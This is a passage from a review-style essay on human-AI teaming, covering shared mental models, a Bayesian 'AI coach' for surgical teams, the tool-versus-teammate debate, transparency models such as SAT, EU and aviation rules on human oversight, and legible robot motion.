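Measuring a shared mental model is even harder, because researchers can't interview an AI and many systems can't report what they would predict. One of the few studies with people and virtual characters, from 2018, found that shared understanding correlated with trust and performance, but the researchers measured shared understanding by asking people to rate it. A high rating doesn't show that understanding is actually shared, since a nurse who trusts an out-of-date score would also give one.

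### Writing down the machine's side

In 2017, Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed a framework for robots that is the most explicit attempt to specify what a machine should represent. Each robot stores statements about the team in formal logic. These describe members' capabilities, such as that a certain medic can triage a victim, as well as current goals, plans, beliefs, roles and ranks. They also include obligations, such as that a member must adopt a superior's plan unless it would defeat a common goal. The robot also estimates how tired and overloaded people are from signs such as heart rate and speech. "Belief" here means only that the software stores a statement and draws conclusions from it.

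Rules keep the statements up to date. If one member proposes a goal and another accepts it, the software records that both believe the second member has that goal. If a member hears a teammate's report, the software records that that member believes it, because the framework assumes that teammates tell the truth.

In their example, a robot at a disaster site finds a victim who needs care it cannot give. The nearest medic is working in heat and heavy protective gear. Without the framework, the robot calls the medic over but turns out not to have the supplies, so it contacts other robots one by one while the medic waits. With the framework, the robot has a record of who has the supplies and an estimate that treatment will take ten minutes. It arranges a delivery before the medic arrives and goes on to other victims in the meantime.

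This scenario is hypothetical, and Scheutz and his co-authors had implemented only parts of the framework. More fundamentally, the framework includes no way to compare its record of a teammate's beliefs with what the teammate actually thinks. If a robot reports by radio that a corridor has collapsed, its software may record that the medic now believes the corridor is closed, even though the medic's radio had cut out and the medic never heard the report. For this reason, *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* objects to the word "shared". The founding literature used it for a condition that arises between teammates when their knowledge overlaps, whereas the framework treats a shared mental model as something one robot can have.

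The same objection applies to the first experiment. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), Gervits, Thurston and colleagues implemented the framework and reported a benefit in a virtual task with people and several robots. The robots shared a model with one another, but the researchers did not measure the people's mental models. The result is evidence for a useful but smaller claim, that robots coordinate better when they keep a common record.

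The difference between the record and the medic's actual belief matters most when the medic is mistaken. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs to others, including false ones. In the standard test, a child hears that Sally left a marble in a basket and that Anne moved it while Sally was away. From about the age of four, most children correctly say that Sally will look in the basket. Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022), in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, argue that AI systems need an artificial theory of mind, partly because a system that can represent a person's false belief can help to correct it. On the ward, the tool would need separate entries for "a new blood result has arrived" and "the nurse has seen it". The paper's argument is conceptual and does not cover particular modelling techniques.

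### Inferring from actions that two models have diverged

A system cannot directly observe what people believe, so it has to infer their beliefs from what they do. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing this in cardiac surgery. The "AI coach" is software that would watch a human team and detect when its members' mental models diverge.

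One of their two cases concerns protamine, a drug that reverses the blood thinner heparin after the patient comes off the heart-lung machine. Heparin is always given as a single dose, but protamine must be given gradually, over five to ten minutes, because it can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee anaesthetist may wrongly expect to give it all at once, as has happened in at least one documented case, and the surgeon may not notice because a sterile drape hangs between them.

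Let *x* be a team member's belief about the task, here either "gradual" or "single dose". The coach starts with a prior probability *p*(*x*) for each belief. It also has a policy for each member, π(*a* | *s*, *x*), which is the probability that a person with belief *x* will take action *a* when the task is in state *s*. After it has observed a series of states and actions,

*p*(*x* | observations) ∝ *p*(*x*) × π(*a*₀ | *s*₀, *x*) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *x*) × …

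The coach calculates this separately for each member, picks each member's most probable belief, and reports a misalignment if these beliefs differ. The probabilities for how the patient and the operation change drop out of the formula because they depend on what people do rather than what they believe.

The numbers in this example are invented. The coach is already almost certain that the surgeon expects gradual dosing, and initially puts the probability that the trainee expects a single dose at 10%. The trainee has three chances to ask a question or give an update, and stays silent each time. Trainees who correctly expect gradual dosing stay silent at 60% of such points, and those who expect a single dose stay silent at 80%. These rates are consistent with the assumption of Seo and colleagues that trainees who communicate more are less likely to be mistaken. The trainee then prepares a single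 injection.

| What the coach observes | Probability if the trainee expects gradual dosing | Probability if the trainee expects a single dose | Updated probability that the trainee expects a single dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 10% |
| Three silences | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 21% |
| Preparation of a single injection | 0.1 | 0.8 | 68% |

The 21% is 0.1 × 0.512 divided by (0.1 × 0.512 + 0.9 × 0.216). Under the coach's rule, the system reports a misalignment only at the last step, when "single dose" becomes the more probable belief, and that is probably too late. Asking the trainee takes a few seconds and the reaction can kill, so a probability of 21% would already justify the question. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 50% instead of 10%, the three silences alone would raise the probability to 70%. The system would also assign the same probability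 to a quiet trainee who understands the task perfectly.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on 300 simulated operations, in 155 of which the trainee had the wrong idea. When the surgeon asked for protamine, before any error was possible, the coach had identified 119 of the 155 (76.8%). Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies about 65 false warnings among the 145 teams whose models agreed. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less critical when lives are at stake, but real trainees are presumably wrong much less than half the time. If 20 in 1,000 were wrong and the coach flagged teams at the same rates, it would give about 15 true warnings and 440 false ones, and surgical teams would soon ignore it. With a more realistic prior, the coach would give fewer false warnings but miss more of the errors.

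In the other case, a nurse at the operating table asks a second nurse, who works outside the sterile area, to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The coach does not know which item the first nurse asked for, but it has to work out whether the second nurse understood the request. It detected 75.9% of the misunderstandings within five steps of the request and 98.5% by the end of the task.

Both tests make the method look better than it is, because the coach used the same policies that had generated the simulated behaviour. In a real operating theatre, somebody would have to specify those policies or train software to learn them, and sensors would have to capture everything the staff did. The calculation also detects only that people disagree, not who is right. The surgeon was right here because the researchers had set up the simulation that way.

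For a person and an AI, one side of the comparison is easier, since the system can look up its own state. The early-warning tool could have a record that its score uses midnight readings, and infer from the nurse's actions whether the nurse is treating the score as current. (Other methods work in the opposite direction and change the AI's plans to fit what an observer will infer.)

### Stored knowledge or interaction?

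The work so far treats team cognition as knowledge that each member stores. In *Interactive team cognition* (2013), the psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues reject that starting point and propose that team cognition is an activity, that researchers should study it at the level of the whole team, and that it is inseparable from its context. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Secret of Building Successful Teams* quotes Cooke's example of a nurse, a surgeon and an anaesthetist, who may work effectively "even with very little shared knowledge". Their effectiveness may rise and fall during a single operation as they communicate.

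The protamine case fits either account. The trainee had a false belief, but it did harm only because nobody said anything. If the trainee had announced "test dose going in" or "giving all of it now", the surgeon would have known at once which dose it was, whatever the two had learned beforehand. But one account suggests teaching trainees about protamine, while the other suggests having them announce the dose and wait for the surgeon to confirm it.

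*Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) argues that a person or machine can pass a test without the knowledge it was meant to detect, then fail when the question changes slightly. The paper proposes replacing the single test with a series of probes in ordinary language to find where understanding fails. If this is right, a questionnaire before a mission is weak evidence that a crew and its AI will still understand each other two hours into it.

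The evidence from human teams does not settle the dispute. In the flight-simulator experiment with students, similar mental models had no further link to performance once the quality of the pairs' teamwork was taken into account. The theory of shared mental models predicts this result, but we would also expect it if performance depended mostly on the pairs' interaction and similar models were partly a by-product of that interaction. Stored knowledge has its clearest advantage when team members have no time to interact.

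Cooke's side has more support on what human-AI teams should aim for. The research review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that these teams function better when they use the differences between people and AI than when they try to reproduce human teamwork. This finding counts against similarity as a goal, but it is consistent with the idea of compatible models that the fighter crew illustrated.

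### Tool or teammate?

Researchers disagree about whether to call an AI system a member of the team. Lyons and colleagues defend the "human-autonomy team" as distinct from a person using automation, and they treat the social side of teamwork as central to it. Chen and colleagues write that machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and other critics would rather call AI a powerful tool. They argue that the word "teammate" misstates what the system can do and who is responsible. A nurse would expect a human colleague to mention anything odd about a patient, even if that was not their job. A tool that calculates a score from recorded readings will not do this, and it cannot be held responsible for the outcome.

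The worry about responsibility is plausible. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes how a system that issues maintenance warnings might join the team's meetings, justify its warnings and discuss what to do about them. Oversight of the system would become "critical discourse" with a new colleague. This might save staff some effort, but supervisors have less control over a system if they have to win an argument with it than if they can simply overrule it.

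*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about capability from a study of an AI agent whose developers had instructed it to behave like a friendly member of the team. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used the agent over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams. The users had no existing mental model for such an agent, so each worked out separately what it was and how it should behave. They tended to feel that it should earn its independence gradually. The agent also had trouble with the teams' unwritten conventions. The study covered office work, and the agent's developers were among the paper's co-authors, although the interviewers worked independently of them. Still, it seems that presenting the agent as a teammate did not give people a usable mental model of it.

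Calling the AI system a tool might not have helped much. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, found that how people describe their relation to conversational AI often differs from how they interact with it. Crews overtrusted the Patriot system even though nobody had called it a teammate.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which also includes social bonding. Many experiments on AI "teammates" fall well short of that. Qadri and colleagues cite Hughes and Habli's review of 53 such experiments, nearly half of which studied what the reviewers call an assistant, where one person and one AI take turns and the person always starts. By contrast, a good tool could meet two of the requirements for a teammate listed in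 *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*: mutual predictability and "directability", which means that the pilot can redirect the system.

*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a paper presented at the BritCHI conference in November 2026, separates questions that the labels "tool" and "teammate" combine. According to RC Trust's summary, *Tool or Team-Mate?*, these are what a system does, how people experience it and what responsibility it should bear, and the answers need not agree. For example, an assistant may do a colleague's work and feel like a colleague, but still be unable to take on a colleague's legal or ethical responsibilities. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

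This reply answers the objection about responsibility well, because a hospital can make it a rule that the nurse decides, however the tool feels to work with. It is less effective against the objection about capability. If a chatty interface leads the nurse to expect a colleague's common sense, a written policy will not change that expectation.

### What is left if the AI is a tool

Most of the design case still holds if the AI system is a tool rather than a teammate, because operators need an accurate model of its capabilities, current mode and error boundary either way. Much of the experimental evidence also comes from arrangements in which the AI worked like a tool, if Hughes and Habli are right about what the experiments studied.

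An AI system needs a model of the operator only if it adapts to the operator. For example, designers may let software delay an alert or take over a task when it infers that the operator is overloaded. Because that inference can be wrong, the operator needs to know what the software has inferred and what it will do as a result. Calling the software a tool makes this easy to overlook, because ordinary tools have no model of their user.

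The argument by analogy with human teams is weakened most. The correlation of .38 between team cognition and performance was found in teams of people who could all learn about one another, ask questions and care about the result. When an AI's behaviour is fixed, only the operator can adapt during the work, and designers have to build in whatever a good colleague would do unprompted. For example, a colleague who knew that the readings were four hours old would probably mention it, but the early-warning tool will report their age only if a designer has thought to include it.

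## What should an AI system show the people who work with it?

Designers decide what an AI system shows its operator, and since the early 2000s human factors researchers have published several sets of guidance to help them, which overlap a good deal. Under this guidance, the system should show what it is doing, why, what it expects to happen and how sure it is, and the operator should be able to act on that information. The guidance is less definite about how much of this an operator can take in while working.

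### Automation as a "team player"

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) bases its requirements for machines on how people coordinate with one another. In its account, people who work together enter a tacit agreement, the "Basic Compact", to put the common goal ahead of their own short-term ones, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before they drop out. They also need to be able to predict and redirect each other, and to maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

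The rule about dropping out implies that a system must signal when it is failing or about to fail. Klein and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with ice on its wings. If the ice reduces lift more on one side than the other, the automation compensates without telling the crew, whereas a human pilot who had to hold the controls further and further over would probably mention it. The crew may discover the problem only when the automation nears the limit of its authority, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly.

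A system must also make its status and intentions obvious. People can often guess what a colleague is thinking by imagining themselves in the same position, but this rarely works with a machine. One result is the automation surprises that airline pilots experience. Klein and colleagues therefore reject the advice, sometimes given to developers, to make automation barely noticeable.

Putting something on a screen doesn't guarantee that anyone notices it. During an Army exercise the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of the staff had seen it and called to check. Engineers usually address this problem by adding an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to sound too early, when nobody needs to do anything, or too late.

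Several of the challenges require the system to recognise when the operator is in trouble, interpret signals such as pauses, and take part in renegotiating goals. A planner that accepts a set of goals and returns a finished plan gives the operator no chance to object that the goals have changed. Some of these requirements conflict, since a system may become harder for the operator to predict the more it adapts to their way of working. The tenth challenge limits the other nine, because the whole team has to keep down the time spent sending, reading and checking signals.

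### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, complained that lists of good teamwork habits give engineers little practical guidance. They proposed three requirements, each of which applies to both the person and the machine:

- Observability: each can see the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings.
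- Predictability: each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a well-timed warning.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate observability, predictability and directability with an earlier robot that could steer around obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive over one. When it couldn't tell, it sent a picture of the obstacle to the operator's handheld screen with a yes-or-no question. The picture makes the obstacle observable, and the screen doesn't have to show anything else about the robot's vision. The operator's answer directs the robot, and the operator can predict that the robot will ask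 when it needs help. The operator also had to know that the robot would decide for itself if no answer came in time.

Designers should therefore aim for only as much of each property as the work needs. In Johnson and colleagues' method, the designer goes through the task step by step and notes who can do each step, how reliably, and who could help. The designer then works out what each party must see, predict and be able to change for that help to be useful.

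The team used this method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Next, the team let the operator step through the script with a preview of each movement. The operator could then see a mistake coming, but could only abort and write a new script. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In five attempts at the hose task, the operator ran 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered each time.

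The team won the competition with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The win is weak evidence for the method because the 26 teams also differed in many other ways. The script's history is stronger evidence because the team added one capability at a time to the same robot and could see which problem each addition solved.

The hose task also gives a reason to keep crude manual controls. The operator gave 99% of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red when the robot couldn't reach the position. The other 1% needed joint-by-joint control, and without it the team would have failed three of its five attempts. A designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed the joint-by-joint one.

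### The three levels of the SAT model

An AI system must be observable, but its designer still has to decide what to put on the screen. The best-known answer is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which the psychologist Jessie Chen and her colleagues published in 2014. It specifies what an agent (in this literature, a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence) must show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the levels and three research programmes that used them.

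At level 1, the agent shows its current state, goals, intentions and plans, so the operator can see what it is doing. At level 2, it shows its reasoning and the constraints it considered, so the operator can notice when it is relying on a false or irrelevant assumption. For example, an agent might plan around three constraints when the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. If the operator sees only the finished plan, they have no reason to suspect that a better one exists.

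At level 3, the agent shows what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are. The 2018 paper notes that showing uncertainty can increase people's trust in a less reliable system, because they learn that it can identify its own limits. The added trust is appropriate only if the system shows more uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong. If it were confident but wrong about unusual cases and uncertain about easy ones, operators would learn the wrong error boundary.

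Endsley's levels build on one another, since people can hardly understand what they haven't perceived. But the SAT levels are independent, so a designer can show the agent's projections without its reasoning. The 2018 version adds communication from the person to the agent and covers the division of work between them. One prototype, a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad, displays its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. If it has mistaken a rest stop for an ambush, the soldiers can see that its next move will be based on that error.

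### An example: which vehicle to send

IMPACT, a research programme funded by the US Department of Defense, developed an agent that recommends how to use several uncrewed vehicles at once. A simplified civilian version shows what each SAT level contributes.

Imagine a container port on a foggy night. A sensor on the fence near the north gate goes off, and a security supervisor has to find out who is there. The supervisor has a drone and a ground vehicle, and an AI recommends which to send.

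| SAT level | What the screen shows | What the supervisor can predict | What control the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: goals and actions | Goal: identify whoever is at the north gate. Recommendation: send the drone along the quay. The ground vehicle stays at the south gate. | Where the drone will go, and what will remain elsewhere | Accept, refuse or choose the other vehicle |
| 2: reasoning | The drone would arrive first. Sending the ground vehicle would leave the south gate uncovered. | What would change the recommendation, such as a guard at the south gate | Change a priority or remove a constraint, then ask for a new recommendation |
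| 3: projections and uncertainty | Drone: 4 minutes, 70% chance of a clear identification. Ground vehicle: 9 minutes, 95%. The fog reading is 40 minutes old. | When the result will arrive, and how likely the plan is to fail | Send both vehicles, redirect one on the way or recall it |

The supervisor also has information that the AI lacks. A fuel tanker will reach the north gate in 12 minutes, and somebody must decide before then whether to stop it. With only level 1 on the screen, the recommendation looks sensible. Level 2 shows that the AI recommends the drone because it is faster, and that it is holding back the ground vehicle to cover the south gate. If a guard is on duty there tonight, the supervisor can remove that constraint.

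Level 3 shows why the supervisor should send the drone and the ground vehicle at the same time. The drone takes 4 minutes and the ground vehicle takes 9, so sending the ground vehicle only after the drone fails would take 13 minutes, and the tanker arrives in 12. The drone alone gives a 70% chance of an identification in time, and the ground vehicle alone gives 95%. Sending both at once gives 1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 98.5% if their failures are independent. They probably aren't, since the same fog affects both, so the true figure is likely between 95% and 98.5%.

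If the tanker were due in 6 minutes, only the drone could arrive in time and the AI's recommendation would be right. Whether to follow the recommendation therefore depends on when the tanker is due. The system doesn't have that information, but its display lets the supervisor see where it matters.

The percentages also need to be accurate. A figure of 70% is useful only if drones succeed about seven times in ten in fog like this, and the supervisor can't check that during the alarm. A single percentage can hide the source of the doubt. The National Academies committee distinguishes uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether a decision will have the desired result. At the port, the questions would be whether the fog reading is still current, whether the shape at the fence is a person, whether the fog will thicken, and whether a clear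 picture would settle what to do about the tanker. The supervisor can answer the first in seconds by asking for a new reading, but will know to ask only if the screen shows that the reading is old.

The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the others. The National Academies report summarises a NATO working group's five conditions for meaningful human control. The person needs freedom of choice, a way to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. A display can help with the last two, but it doesn't give more choice to a supervisor whose only alternative to "accept" is to steer a vehicle by hand.

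### What must be live, and what people can learn beforehand

Some of what an operator needs to know can be left off the screen during the work. But in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) considers live transparency more useful than explanations for fast-moving work, because people have no time to study the reasons behind each recommendation.

According to Endsley, an AI system should show the information it perceives, how it interprets that information, and what it projects will happen. It should also show its mode, its goals, the functions it currently has, how well it is performing them, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the present situation and the one coming up. The operator also needs to know the source and reliability of the information, and the system's confidence in its assessments. Endsley groups these needs into awareness of the task, of the AI, and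 of the teamwork between operator and AI. At the port, an example of each would be the fog, how well the AI copes with it, and who is currently steering the ground vehicle.

A second argument for live displays applies more to AI than to older automation. A system that learns, or that its developer updates, can change after the operator has formed a mental model of it. A live display can show the change even if the operator has missed it. Slides from a National Academies (2019) collection make this point to designers: "Can't just train once and be done".

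The National Academies committee reports Christopher Miller's argument that operators in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate an AI while using it, so they have to gain their understanding beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee did not settle the question and asked for research on when operators should receive each kind of information.

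The two positions are easier to reconcile if designers sort facts by how fast they change. The port's AI always picks the fastest vehicle, so the supervisor can learn that once, but the age of the fog reading changes by the minute, so it has to be on the screen. An error boundary needs to be both taught in advance and shown on the screen. A nurse can learn that the early-warning tool performs poorly for patients who have had recent surgery, but may not remember during a night shift which patients those are. A small mark beside their scores would show the nurse where the rule applies.

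The hardest item on Endsley's list is whether the system can handle the present situation. An AI often cannot detect that it is outside the conditions it was built for, so Endsley calls for systems that are more aware of their own limits. Until they are, a green light marked "operating normally" could do more harm than no light. The National Academies committee notes that several researchers recommend showing the raw data behind a system's assessment. A supervisor who can see the drone's camera image can easily spot a lens covered in salt, even when the software has not detected it.

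### Screen space, attention and information nobody can use

At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, an 80-word display would take 20 seconds to read, a third of the time the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. An operator with six vehicles would need two minutes to read six such displays, one for each vehicle, and by then the first would be out of date.

Designers can save reading time by using icons and simple graphics, or by showing details only on request. But an operator asks for the reasons behind a recommendation when something about it looks odd, and at the port the level 1 display looked entirely sensible. Information that would correct a false belief is therefore poorly suited to on-request display. The National Academies committee lists whether to show information continuously, sequentially or on request among the questions that still need research.

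Extra information can also mislead people who don't know what it implies. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment in which people made better route decisions when an agent gave its reason for a change, such as dense fog ahead, but adding the age of the report removed the benefit. The researchers suspect that people found the age ambiguous, because an hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has cleared or that it has spread. The simple repair to the early-warning tool, printing the age of the readings beside the score, could mislead people in the same way. "Readings 4 hours old: take new ones before relying on this score" would be safer than "4 h".

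A useful test is to ask whether the operator would act differently if the information were different. If the ground vehicle were in the workshop, the drone's 70% would no longer affect which vehicle to send, but it should stay on the screen because it would still affect whether to stop the tanker. The internal settings of the AI's image classifier would affect neither decision. An engineer may want them to find out why the drone keeps missing people in fog, but can look them up the next day.

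Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective*, a paper on digital assistants for aviation, similarly warn that too much information, or irrelevant information, can overwhelm users and leave them less certain. They add that trust may fall when an unreliable system becomes more transparent, and that this fall could well be justified. A designer who judges a display by whether operators trust the system more may therefore reject a good one. (Tests of SAT displays have given mixed results on trust, workload and performance.)

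### Clinicians and AI experts want different information

The guidance so far comes from researchers, but *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) examines what clinicians and AI experts consider worth knowing about an AI tool. It reanalyses interviews from 2024 with eight of each in the Netherlands about systems that support clinical decisions. The clinicians emphasised how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the AI experts were more concerned with technical characteristics and performance metrics.

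The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting, so one standard information sheet is unlikely to suit everyone. Some clinicians developed informal expertise by experimenting with the systems in practice. This resembles Norman's account of how people adjust a mental model through use, and it has the same weakness when failures are rare.

Sixteen interviews in one country cannot establish what clinicians in general want, and people don't always want the information that would help them most. A nurse needs to know what share of the early-warning tool's alerts are correct, which was about one in seven in the ward example, but might reasonably have no interest in its technical name, "positive predictive value". The disagreement may be partly about wording. "One alert in seven is real, so go and look before you call the team" gives the expert's metric in a form the clinician can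 act on.

Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors in the systems. A better display would not solve this problem, because a clinician who sees that a score is doubtful still needs to know whom to tell and what happens if overriding it turns out to be a mistake.

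### How the guidance enters rules

Several regulators have turned parts of this advice into requirements or official principles. The most general law is the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known limitations, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Endsley would have people learn most of this beforehand. However, the provider must give these instructions to the hospital, not directly to the nurse. A provider could describe the error boundary accurately in a document that nobody on the ward has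 seen, much as the Patriot test results did not reach the crews. The Act separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 is closer to the design guidance. Providers must build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

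- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

The first three concern observability and predictability, and the last two directability. But Article 14 doesn't specify what should be on the screen, how much time the operator must have, or how often operators must catch failures for oversight to count as effective. A provider might satisfy a reader of Article 14 with a stop button. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), is more demanding but has no legal force. It recommends that developers of safety-critical AI test it with representative users in realistic conditions and demonstrate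 that operators can detect poor performance and take over in the time available, even when distracted or inattentive.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the human oversight duties unchanged. The date for systems inside products covered by other EU safety laws is now August 2028. This fits the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), in which the Act takes full effect in 2028. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

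Other transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. They include requirements such as telling people they are dealing with an AI, which does little to help an operator who already knows. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a modern equivalent of Patriot.

The AI Act leaves the detailed rules for aircraft to aviation law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI applications into three levels, which Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues list as assistance to humans, human-AI teaming and advanced automation. At the third level, a person may or may not be able to override the system. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers the first two levels. In November 2025, the agency proposed turning its guidance into formal specifications.

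The concept paper covers display design in more detail than the AI Act does. Applicants should explain clearly, let users ask for more detail, and time explanations to suit the urgency of the situation. For teaming applications, the system should also support situation awareness that it shares with the user. The applicant decides how much detail to give and when, which is reasonable because a cockpit in an emergency and an airport planning office need different displays. However, two applicants could give pilots quite different information about similar systems and both meet the guidance.

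In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published transparency principles for medical devices. They define transparency as how clearly appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They recommend describing known biases, failure modes and gaps in the data, and explaining how the device should fit into clinical work, which is close to what the Dutch clinicians wanted. They also suggest using the whole user interface, including alarms and training, to provide information when people need it in their work.

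These are guiding principles, so manufacturers need not follow them exactly. The words "when available" leave open whether a manufacturer must be able to explain an output. For the early-warning tool, the principles would support including a warning about patients who have had surgery and showing when the last readings were taken, but they set no limit on how old a reading can be and still support a score.

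## How can an AI system's actions be made predictable?

Operators have little time to read displays, but they often see what a system does, such as when a robot moves in front of them or planning software gives them a plan to approve. Designers can therefore make a system more predictable by having it choose actions that operators can interpret. Researchers have tried this with robots' movements, robots' plans, and advice to air traffic controllers.

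### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Making a robot's movements predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early. Suppose a robot arm in a hospital pharmacy is about to pick up one of two vials, and a pharmacist must stop it if it goes for the wrong one. The most predictable movement is a straight reach, but if the vials are close together, a straight reach for either one looks much the same at first. If the arm first swings out to the right, the movement is less efficient, but the pharmacist can tell sooner that it is going for the right-hand vial.

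Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. They assume that people expect efficient movement, and represent inefficiency by a cost *C*, such as the length of the path. The predictability score of a whole path is exp(−*C*), so it falls as the path gets longer. For legibility, the robot needs a model of how the observer infers the goal:

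*P*(*G* | *S*→*Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C*(*S*→*Q*) − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) ÷ exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

Here *S* is the starting point, *Q* is where the hand is now, and *G* is a possible goal. *P*(*G*) is how likely the observer thought that goal was beforehand, and *C*(*S*→*Q*) is the cost of the movement so far. *V*(*Q*, *G*) and *V*(*S*, *G*) are the lowest possible costs of reaching *G* from *Q* and from *S*. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1. In words, a goal is probable if the movement so far would be an efficient way to reach it.

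The legibility score averages the observer's belief over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

In this formula, *p*(*t*) is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal at time *t*, and both integrals run from 0 to *T*, the end of the movement. The weight *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, which makes early certainty count more than late certainty.

In the pharmacy, suppose both vials stand 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The pharmacist initially considers them equally likely, and each 5 cm of path counts as one unit in the formula. Because the vials are also equally far from the start, only the difference between the remaining distances matters. Halfway along a straight reach for the right-hand vial, the hand is 20.6 cm from that vial and 25 cm from the other. This difference of 4.4 cm, or 0.88 units,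 gives the right-hand vial a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.88)) = 71%.

The alternative is a bent path, on which the hand moves diagonally until it is directly in front of the right-hand vial and then goes straight forward. If the hand advances 10 cm a second on either path, the pharmacist's belief in the correct vial develops like this:

| Time | Weight *f*(*t*) | Straight path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|---|
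| 0 seconds | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 second | 3 | 58% | 77% |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 71% | 84% |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 88% | 92% |
| 4 seconds | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| Legibility score (weighted average) | | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The bent path is 7% longer, at 44.1 cm instead of 41.2 cm, but the pharmacist is 77% sure after one second instead of about 2.4 seconds. If the arm has chosen the wrong vial, the pharmacist has over a second more to stop it.

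### Do people read the motion as the model predicts?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the difference between legible and predictable movements with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some rated how well each movement matched the one they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the movement's goal, and earlier correct answers scored more points. This second group averaged 6.75 points for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 expected from random guessing. The first group rated the predictable movements 0.8 points closer to what they had imagined, on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation.

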